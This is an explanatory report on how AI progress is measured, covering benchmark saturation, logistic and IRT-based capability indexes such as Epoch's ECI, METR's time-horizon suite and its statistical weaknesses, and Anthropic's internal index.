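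$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

At $x = 0$ the model scores 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of solving an item by about 2.7, but the gain in score depends on the starting score. One unit raises a score of 50% to 73%, but raises a score of 95% only to about 98%.

Suppose six successive models take the same 300 items, and each is exactly one unit better than the last.

| Ability above difficulty | Score | Gain over previous model | Gain in standard errors |
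|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 6.0 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 4.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 3.2 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points | 2.0 |
| 5 | 99% | 1 point | 1.3 |

The figures in the last column assume the two scores are independent. A paired comparison would raise those figures by a third or more, but the final step would still be indistinguishable from chance.

A line through the first three scores rises by 19 points per model, and a line through the last three rises by 2. The slope ratio is about 0.1, so progress appears to have slowed by 90% even though it was steady. Real changes are also hard to see at the flat end of the curve. If the model after the one at 95% had improved by two units instead of one, it would have scored 99.3% instead of 98.2%. On this set, doubling the rate of progress would add about three correct answers. A flattening score is therefore weak evidence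 that models are improving more slowly.

An analyst can convert scores back into abilities with the inverse of the curve, $x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which would make this series straight again. But the conversion magnifies noise near the top. One more correct answer raises the estimated ability by 0.01 units for a model that solves 150 of the 300 items, and by 0.23 for a model that solves 295. If all the items are equally hard, 300 items at a score of 95% measure ability about as precisely as 54 items would at 50%, and at 98% they measure it about as precisely as 21 would.

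Real sets mix easy and hard items, so the remaining information is concentrated in a few of them. In the formal model that Esposito and Zhang (2026) present in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, an item separates the best systems most sharply when its difficulty is close to their ability, and items that all of them solve or all of them fail contribute almost nothing. Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of writing useful items rises ever more steeply as models improve, because fewer experts can write them. METR's intervals for the newest models have similarly widened because few of its tasks are still hard for them.

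### False ceilings and hidden floors

Faulty answer keys put the highest possible score below 100%. Suppose 18 of the 300 items have a wrong key, so that correct answers to them earn no marks. A perfect model then scores 94%, and models three and four units above the set's difficulty score 89.5% and 92.3%. Someone who assumes the ceiling is 100% would think the stronger of these two models could gain nearly 8 more points, when it can gain fewer than 2.

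Converting scores to abilities doesn't help if the analyst uses the wrong ceiling. The ordinary formula turns these two scores into abilities of 2.15 and 2.48, so the one-unit step shrinks to a third of its true size. The same error barely matters at lower abilities, where a step from 0 to 1 comes out as 0.9. A modest number of wrong answer keys can therefore create an apparent slowdown even on a scale meant to remove it. The original FrontierMath was an extreme case, with so many faulty problems that a perfect model could score little more than 60% on its hardest tier.

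Scores near zero hide progress in the same way. Models that improve by one unit at a time from a very low level would score 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%. The gains grow from 3 points to 23, so steady progress looks like acceleration. Models that all score 0% can't be ranked. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing scores 25%, so that is the floor. Scores that climb from the bottom of a set's range to the top will usually seem to speed up and then slow down, regardless of how fast the models are improving.

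### How common is saturation?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation on 60 text-only benchmarks and found it high or very high on 29, including 14 where it was very high. The share with high or very high saturation was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. In a regression on many features, a benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

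For each benchmark, the index from Akhtar and colleagues divides the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio $R$. The index is $e^{-R^2}$, so a value near 1 means that the top five are too close together to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues define a saturated benchmark as one whose best models are also close to its ceiling, but the formula doesn't test for this separately, so five models bunched together at 20% could also get a high value.

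The standard error in the formula uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. A set of 300 items therefore counts as about 17. If the best model scores 90% on such a set and the fifth best scores 85%, the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error it would be 0.03, which counts as low. The two versions rank benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same category, so the count of "29 of 60" depends much more on this choice than the ranking does. The formula also gives larger sets a lower index for the same gap in scores, which accounts for part of the apparent benefit of size.

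Keeping a set private does not stop ordinary saturation, in which a model solves nearly every item because it has become good at the task. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference between private and public benchmarks, but they had only four private ones, so they could have detected only a very large effect.

If a set's items are sound and cover the skill well, a score near the ceiling means that models have learned the task. A developer can then keep the set to check that later models haven't lost the ability, but it no longer helps estimate how fast models are improving.

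### Anthropic's research tasks run out of room

Anthropic used a suite of automated research tasks to show that its models could not yet greatly speed up AI development. A model that failed the tasks probably lacked skills it would need to do so, but one that passed might still lack others. By April 2026, when Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview, recent models had crossed the thresholds on all but one task. This table gives the results for five of the tasks, with the human working time that Anthropic considers equivalent to each threshold.

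| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecast a series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speed up training of a language model | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Train a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
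| Write a compiler (tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |

Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that its models fell short. It kept reporting these results as a comparison between models but did not use them for its safety decision, which it based mainly on staff's experience of working with the model. It stopped reporting the tasks scored between 0 and 1 because they no longer separated recent models. (The compiler task stayed, although a pass rate can't exceed 100%.)

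A task with no maximum score can't saturate in the ordinary sense, which makes it attractive for tracking progress. But its units are hard to interpret, and it's unclear which scale a trend should use. On the training task, the speed-up rose by 17 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and by 18 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so the two steps look about equal. In ratios, progress slowed, because the first step doubled the speed-up and the second multiplied it by only 1.5. Anthropic's thresholds for low-level code imply a third scale, based on hours of human work. Going from 4× to 200× corresponds to seven extra hours, and going from 200× to 300× corresponds to 32.

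### Reading how models solve the items

Two models may solve the same item very differently, and the developer has transcripts of both attempts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether these transcripts reveal ability when the scores no longer do. It simulated saturation with past models. For each half-year, it took the models from the previous half-year as a reference group and called an item saturated if the group's three strongest models had all solved it. It then tried to predict newer models' ability on the remaining, harder items, using only the transcripts in which those newer models had solved saturated items.

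In the best method, an AI judge read two correct solutions to the same item and picked the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. Many such comparisons placed each new model relative to older ones of known ability. The method's average squared error across 16 models and four fields was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Rating solutions one at a time, or using simple features such as length, did not do significantly better than the baseline.

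That is a 5.3-fold reduction in squared error, or about 2.3-fold in the typical error, but the baseline was easy to beat. Every model solved all the saturated items it was given, so the baseline could only assign each new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which assumes no progress. Extending the trend would probably have been more accurate. The remaining error is also large for measuring a trend. In coding, where the method worked best, the typical error was about 0.4 units, while the strongest open-weights model gained only about 0.8 units between late 2025 and early 2026.

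The results were less reliable outside coding and cybersecurity, the only two fields where the judge improved significantly on the baseline. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests, one per field for each half-year from early 2024 to early 2026. It did worst in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared in the data. It underestimated their mathematical ability by 2 to 3 units, and hiding their reasoning from the judge only about halved the squared error. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for acceleration, because the method was most misleading when a new kind of model broke with the old trend.

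The study relied mainly on open-weights models because developers of closed models hide the models' reasoning. Removing the reasoning roughly tripled the squared error in three of the four fields. In a separate coding test without the reasoning, the judge still beat the baseline on all six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can read its own models' full reasoning, so it could use this method more effectively than outsiders.

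### Joining sets on one scale

The more common remedy is to introduce a harder set before the old one saturates and put both on one scale. The scaling method comes from item response theory (IRT), which test designers developed to compare people who have taken different exams. It uses the record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate the test-takers' abilities and the questions' difficulty together.

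The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. In the version that Ho and colleagues describe, each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The benchmark's slope $\alpha_b$, which is unrelated to the slope of a trend over time, describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. When $\alpha_b$ is high, a small difference in capability produces a large difference in score, so the benchmark saturates quickly.

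A computer program finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best reproduce all the known scores. The equation contains only differences between capabilities and difficulties, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a unit is also arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving one old benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For its published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

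To see how the linking works, suppose an old Set A and a new Set B each have 300 items and a slope of 1, and Set A has a difficulty of 0. Three models are released at equal intervals, and only Model 2 is tested on both sets.

| | Set A | Set B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model 3 | not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model 1 scored 50% on Set A, which puts it level with that set's difficulty, at 0. Model 2 scored 88% on Set A, which puts it at 2. It scored 27% on Set B, one unit below that set's difficulty, so Set B is at 3. Model 3 scored 73% on Set B, which puts it one unit higher, at 4. By this calculation, progress was steady, with each model two units above the previous one, even though Models 1 and 3 never took the same test. Model 3 would have scored 98% on Set A, so a chart of Set A alone would have shown a slowdown.

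### Why thin overlap is dangerous

The comparison between Model 1 and Model 3 depends entirely on Model 2. Sampling error in the four scores gives the distance of four units a 95% interval of about ±0.55. If Model 2 had scored 98% on Set A instead of 88%, the interval would be ±0.95, because nearly saturated scores measure ability poorly. Model 2 may also have quirks that would bias the comparison however many items the sets contained. If Model 2 had been trained heavily on material like Set B, that set would look easier than it is, and the estimates for Model 3 and every later model tested only on Set B would be too low.

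The example also assumed that we knew Set B's slope. With only one linking model, we can't estimate it from the scores. Each row of this table reproduces all four scores exactly.

| Slope of Set B | Gain, Model 1 to 2 | Gain, Model 2 to 3 | Apparent trend | Model 1's expected score on Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Twice as fast | 12% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Steady | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Half as fast | 0.7% |

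The same results are therefore compatible with the rate of progress having doubled or halved. A simple solution is to run the oldest model on the new set. It would solve about 36, 14 or 2 of the 300 items (last column), and those results are easy to tell apart. Developers tend to skip this test because they already know the old model will do badly.

The real index has far more data, but Ho and colleagues still had only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near the bottom of the curve on them. For its indexes of single fields, such as mathematics, Epoch AI usually requires each model to have scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks, which excludes models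 with almost no informative results.

Another weakness is that the index treats each benchmark as one unit, however many items it contains. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would in effect count it twice. The index also describes every model with a single number, although models have different strengths. Claude models, for example, did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that required understanding images. If the difficult benchmarks that developers add are mostly about programming, progress in programming will make up a growing share of the trend.

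A developer can link its private sets in the same way, as Anthropic does for its own version of the index. Outsiders cannot check how many models connect the old sets to the new ones unless the developer publishes the table of scores.

### Is the scale least precise at the top?

A joined scale can be more precise for the best models than for the weakest, even when many of its benchmarks are close to saturated. To estimate how fast AI prices are falling for models of equal capability, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted a capability scale similar to the ECI to 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The median standard error was 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth. Zhu had expected the opposite, since the best models are close to the ceiling on most benchmarks and saturation should make their estimates the least precise.

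This is because companies and leaderboards test the best models on more benchmarks. Differences in capability alone explained 13% of the variation in standard errors, and adding the number of scores per model raised this to 69%. The models that the scale measures least precisely are mostly obscure ones that few people tested.

This is encouraging for public indexes and suggests that a developer can offset saturation by testing its newest models on many sets. It doesn't show that a developer with five private sets would get the same precision. The standard errors also assume that the logistic curve and the links between old and new benchmarks are correct. If either is wrong, the distances between models could be wrong even when the standard errors are small.

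### Do the units mean anything?

A claim that progress is "twice as fast" needs a scale with equal units. Epoch AI says the ECI has equal units, at least in theory. It considers a 10-point gain from 100 to 110 as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI has equal units. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the difference on the ECI depends on the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. Another curve would space the models differently. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the scores about as well (an $R^2$, or share of variation explained, of 0.868 instead of 0.864), so the data can't show which spacing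 is right. If the analyst lets the shape of the curve differ for each benchmark, the scores determine only the order of the models.

Claims about the speed of progress depend heavily on the choice of scale. When the ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a steady rise of 15 points a year meant an eightfold increase in the horizon each year. Progress that was constant in points was therefore accelerating in hours. Lewis points out that if hours are taken literally, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which raised the horizon from 293 to 719 minutes, would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress put together.

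Lewis also offers an explanation for the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. Around that time, evaluators introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, areas in which the reasoning models released soon afterwards were strong. In Lewis's refit of the index, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as high as older ones. As in the example with Sets A and B, a fit that did not account for a difference of this size would make later progress look about 50% faster than it was. WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is a single benchmark, so its trend involves no switch from older to newer benchmarks.

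This explanation is plausible, but Lewis concedes that it is unproven. The index estimates each benchmark's slope separately, so it may have accounted for the difference correctly. Running more of the pre-2024 models on the newer benchmarks would help settle the question.

The best reply to the general argument is that people can judge a scale by how regular and predictive it is, without first proving that its units are equal. Lewis makes part of this reply using the history of the thermometer. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so early thermometers disagreed about the size of a degree. Physicists still made progress with them and used the results to improve their theories and instruments.

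By this standard the ECI does fairly well. Ho and colleagues gave their model no information about release dates, yet the estimated capabilities of frontier models rose in roughly a straight line over time. They also used about 60% of the models METR had tested to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The correlation had an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

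These results mostly support the order of the models, though, and are much weaker evidence of the distances between them. Lewis found that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a version of the index with quite different spacing could predict time horizons nearly as well. Thermometers with different liquids also gave closely matching measurements of how fast something was warming, whereas the ECI and the time horizon differ even on whether progress is linear or exponential.

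Zhu's price study shows that the spacing between models' capability estimates can matter even when their ranking is settled. The study used ten older benchmarks to connect the early and late parts of its capability scale. Six of them gave different results for equally capable models released in different years, possibly because their questions had leaked into training data. Refitting the scale without those six left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated fall in prices went from about 59% a year to about 32% when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value. With the method chosen in advance, which allows for error in the estimates, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

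The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument about what "twice as fast" means. It describes progress on a particular scale, and another equally defensible scale may give a different ratio. The defenders are right that such a scale can still be useful for forecasting. A developer that says its index is rising twice as fast can also predict the next model's score on a named set, and that prediction could prove wrong.

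Some claims about speed don't require a scale with equal units. If open-weights models reach in October the level that the best closed models reached in April, they are six months behind, and that lag is the same on every scale that ranks the models in the same order.

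## What has METR's suite of a few hundred tasks shown?

METR's time horizon is a good test of how far to trust a trend from a small set. METR has no models of its own to promote, and its suite, which grew from 170 tasks to 228, is about the size of a developer's internal set. It also publishes much of its data, so outsiders have refitted the trend and checked which results hold up. Developers rarely allow this kind of checking. When METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

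### From human times to a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would). For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' guesses or times from its own quality checks.

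It then runs each model six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating. The model's results go into a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the previous section, with task length in place of difficulty. If $t$ is the length of a task, the chance of success is

$$P(t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big).$$

For each model, the fit gives $\beta$, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$, the time horizon. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

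Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6. Its chance of success is 86% on a 15-minute task, 65% on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 14% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is 24 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

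METR calculates its intervals with the bootstrap, refitting the curve many times to resampled tasks and runs. It also resamples whole families of related tasks, because tasks within a family are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count only 79 families among the 228 tasks. Repeated runs also add less information than independent runs would. If runs were independent, METR's statistical model would predict that about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task would be all passes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%.

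Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fits a straight line through the frontier models. The slope is the number of doublings per year, and its inverse is the doubling time.

### From 170 tasks to 228

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported the first version of the trend. It combined the research engineering problems in RE-Bench, tasks from the larger and more varied HCAST, and 66 new short tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

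*How to game the METR plot* points out that even then the suite had only six samples in the 2-to-4-hour range, most of them cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them, possibly because Anthropic had been cautious about training it in hacking. A developer that trained on such contests could have raised its model's horizon considerably without making it better at other long tasks.

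In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or human completion time of 53 more. The tasks it removed or changed were generally confusing, easy to cheat on, or wrongly scored.

| | First version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
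| Models estimated | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2019 is the same in both columns partly because METR didn't rerun the oldest models, such as GPT-2, and used their old horizons in both fits. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% faster on the new suite. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, so the rate of doubling is about 26% higher.

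The new doubling time of 131 days is inside the old interval, but this is weak evidence that the difference is only sampling error. The interval shows how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share most of their tasks. METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had added them as they passed its quality checks, without a strict rule for what the suite should contain.

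The choice of period affects the doubling time more than the revision of the suite does. On the old suite, starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 109. Switching to the revised suite shortens it further, to 89 days.

### Where the extra speed came from

A revision with more long tasks steepened the trend, more by lowering old models' horizons than by raising those of the newest models.

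| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. Nearly nine tenths of the difference comes from the new suite's lower estimate for GPT-4. Much of the change in the trend is therefore a correction to the estimate for a 2023 model, though a forecaster who saw only the faster trend might conclude that recent models were better than people had thought.

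METR had also changed the software it used to run the tasks, which could have distorted the comparison. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR also ran three models on the new suite with both systems, and each model's horizon was almost the same on either one. These results support METR's view that the software explains only a small part of the change.

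METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, which changed its figures again. Horizons published for the same model before and after that date can therefore differ slightly.

### Running out of long tasks

Saturation widens METR's intervals, because the fit can locate a horizon well only if the suite has enough tasks on both sides of it.

| Model and suite | Horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Top of interval divided by bottom |
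|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 3.3 |
| o3, 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5, 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first version | 4.8 | 1.8 to 21 | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 1.1 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 1.1 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 12.5 |

Adding 17 long tasks made the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 much narrower. But Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as wide as Opus 4.5's had been before the revision. At the fastest rate in METR's January figures, one doubling every 89 days, that range covers almost eleven months of progress.

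The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. A rough calculation shows why so few tasks give such a wide interval. If a model solves half of 19 tasks, the 95% interval on its success rate is about ±22 points. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, an error of that size moves the horizon by a factor of about three in either direction.

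In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. The warning was appropriate for a saturated test, but the chart still lacked a precise value for the model most relevant to whether progress was accelerating.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a longer suite on 20 November 2026, with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that METR found models weaker on work that requires judgement. Growth on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential.

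*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news outlet The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Both news articles compare this with a doubling time of about four months, which they attribute to the original chart, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days (4.3 months) that METR estimated in January 2026 for the period since 2023. The new figure would suggest a slight acceleration if compared with four months and an almost doubled pace if compared with seven, but neither comparison is sound unless both trend lines cover the same years. METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was 2.9 months. The new figure is between the two January estimates, so it is compatible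 with progress having continued at the same pace.

The horizons fit this reading. They rose from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different suites and the first could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

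METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve $f$, which can rise steeply in some places and slowly in others:

$$P(t) = \sigma\big(\alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the model's ability, and $\beta$ is the same for all models. A second version also lets individual tasks and task families be harder or easier than is typical for their length. In both versions, the horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

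The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

In cross-validation across task families, both of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models predicted better than a version of METR's method on all twelve measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon estimate was outside METR's 95% interval. Resampling tasks could not have revealed this problem, because the method made the same straight-line assumption for every resample.

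GPT-4's horizon is in the flat stretch, which may help explain why it fell by more than half when METR revised the suite. If task length barely predicts difficulty there, the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are included.

This weakens the trend less than it first appears to. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities ($\alpha$) instead of their horizons, and rescaled them to fit METR's axis, the points almost coincided with METR's original ones and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. This is probably because a model's ability depends on its results across all tasks, and the straight line is nearly right for most of them. So METR's chart is a reasonable record of how ability has grown, but the hours on its axis are less literal than they look, especially at the short end.

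A similar problem could arise with the longest tasks. The data that Nguyen and Fithian used stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If tasks of 40 and 80 hours turn out to be about equally hard for AI, the horizon will pass quickly through that range with little real improvement. If difficulty rises more steeply there, the horizon will seem to stall. METR's November suite extends the trend into this range, so if the pace appears to change in 2027, researchers would need to check how difficulty rises with task length before interpreting that as a change in AI progress.

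### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time humans take on each task as exact, although the figure often comes from a few attempts, leaves out the people who failed, and is sometimes a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries these uncertainties through to the final results.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Including failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because when some experts fail a task, the times of those who succeed underestimate its length. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Random error in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%.

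The doubling time survives because the trend line is on a logarithmic scale. Suppose every human time is too long by the same factor $k$. Every horizon is then too long by $k$ as well, and since

$$\log_2(kh) = \log_2 k + \log_2 h,$$

every point on the chart moves up by the same distance. The line is higher but no steeper. The error still shifts forecast dates, by about five months for a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings at 131 days each).

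An error that grows with task length does change the slope. This could happen if only the strongest experts finish the hardest tasks. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks really take a typical expert one hour, but its 16-hour tasks would take 32, with the error building up evenly in between. A model that progresses from the one-hour tasks to the 16-hour tasks would show four doublings on METR's chart but would really have improved by five, so a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be 105. If METR had instead overestimated, and the 16-hour tasks really took 8 hours, the model would have improved by only three doublings, and the true doubling time would be 175 days.

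ErnestScribbler says the first of these errors, stronger experts on harder tasks, is the only bias that could change the doubling time and can't be tested with public data, and has asked METR for the data needed to test it. The second is also hard to rule out, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and the recent part of the trend depends most on those tasks. METR also thinks its times generally overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires don't know the project beforehand. This wouldn't affect the doubling time if prior knowledge saved the same share of time on every task, but it could easily save a larger share on a two-day task than on a ten-minute one.

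### A forecast from the trend

On 14 January 2026, Cotra used the trend to predict the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, could do tasks of about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40.

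The forecast was very sensitive to the doubling time. The table starts from five hours in November 2025 and projects thirteen months ahead using each of METR's estimates of the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Period and suite | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 20 hours |
| 165 days | Since 2023, first version | 26 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023, 1.1 | 41 hours |
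| 109 days | Since 2024, first version | 62 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024, 1.1 | 109 hours |

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 about two weeks after the forecast. Its central estimate for the period since 2023 implies 41 hours, which was the optimistic end of Cotra's range.

On 5 March, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the January forecast already looked much too conservative. Cotra didn't take the model's estimated horizon of 12 hours literally, because the interval was wide, and relied more on the long tasks it had solved and on outside examples, such as AI agents writing a C compiler. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. That is close to what the fastest rate in the table implies.

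Cotra also doubted that time horizons would remain meaningful at that length. A one-hour bug fix is hard to divide among several people, but a month of software work usually splits into smaller jobs. If agents can split the work themselves, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and measuring longer horizons would add little information.

By autumn, the time horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, had reached the top of Cotra's January range but was well short of the March guess. The comparison is loose because Cotra's guess was about tasks like those in the older suite, and METR has since added more open-ended ones. Even so, the main error in the January forecast was its doubling time. Results from METR's old suite already showed a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, and extending that rate would have predicted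 62 hours instead of the 24 forecast in January.

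## What did Anthropic's internal index show, and did it hold up under outside review?

Anthropic's index draws on far more test results than METR's time horizon, but most of those results are private. Anthropic introduced the index in April 2026, in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, to check whether its models were improving faster than before. The index's trend line bent upwards at the first model Anthropic applied the method to.

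### How Anthropic built the index

The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, uses the same statistical model as Epoch AI's index, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public scores with its own results. The combined data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's. A model tested with and without step-by-step reasoning counted as two.

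Few models and benchmarks appear in both halves of the data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores. The small overlap matters less for a trend in Anthropic's own models, provided Anthropic ran many of the same internal tests on the old and new ones. Anthropic did not publish the table of scores that would show whether it did.

The most important score, Mythos Preview's, was also especially uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model and few were close to its level.

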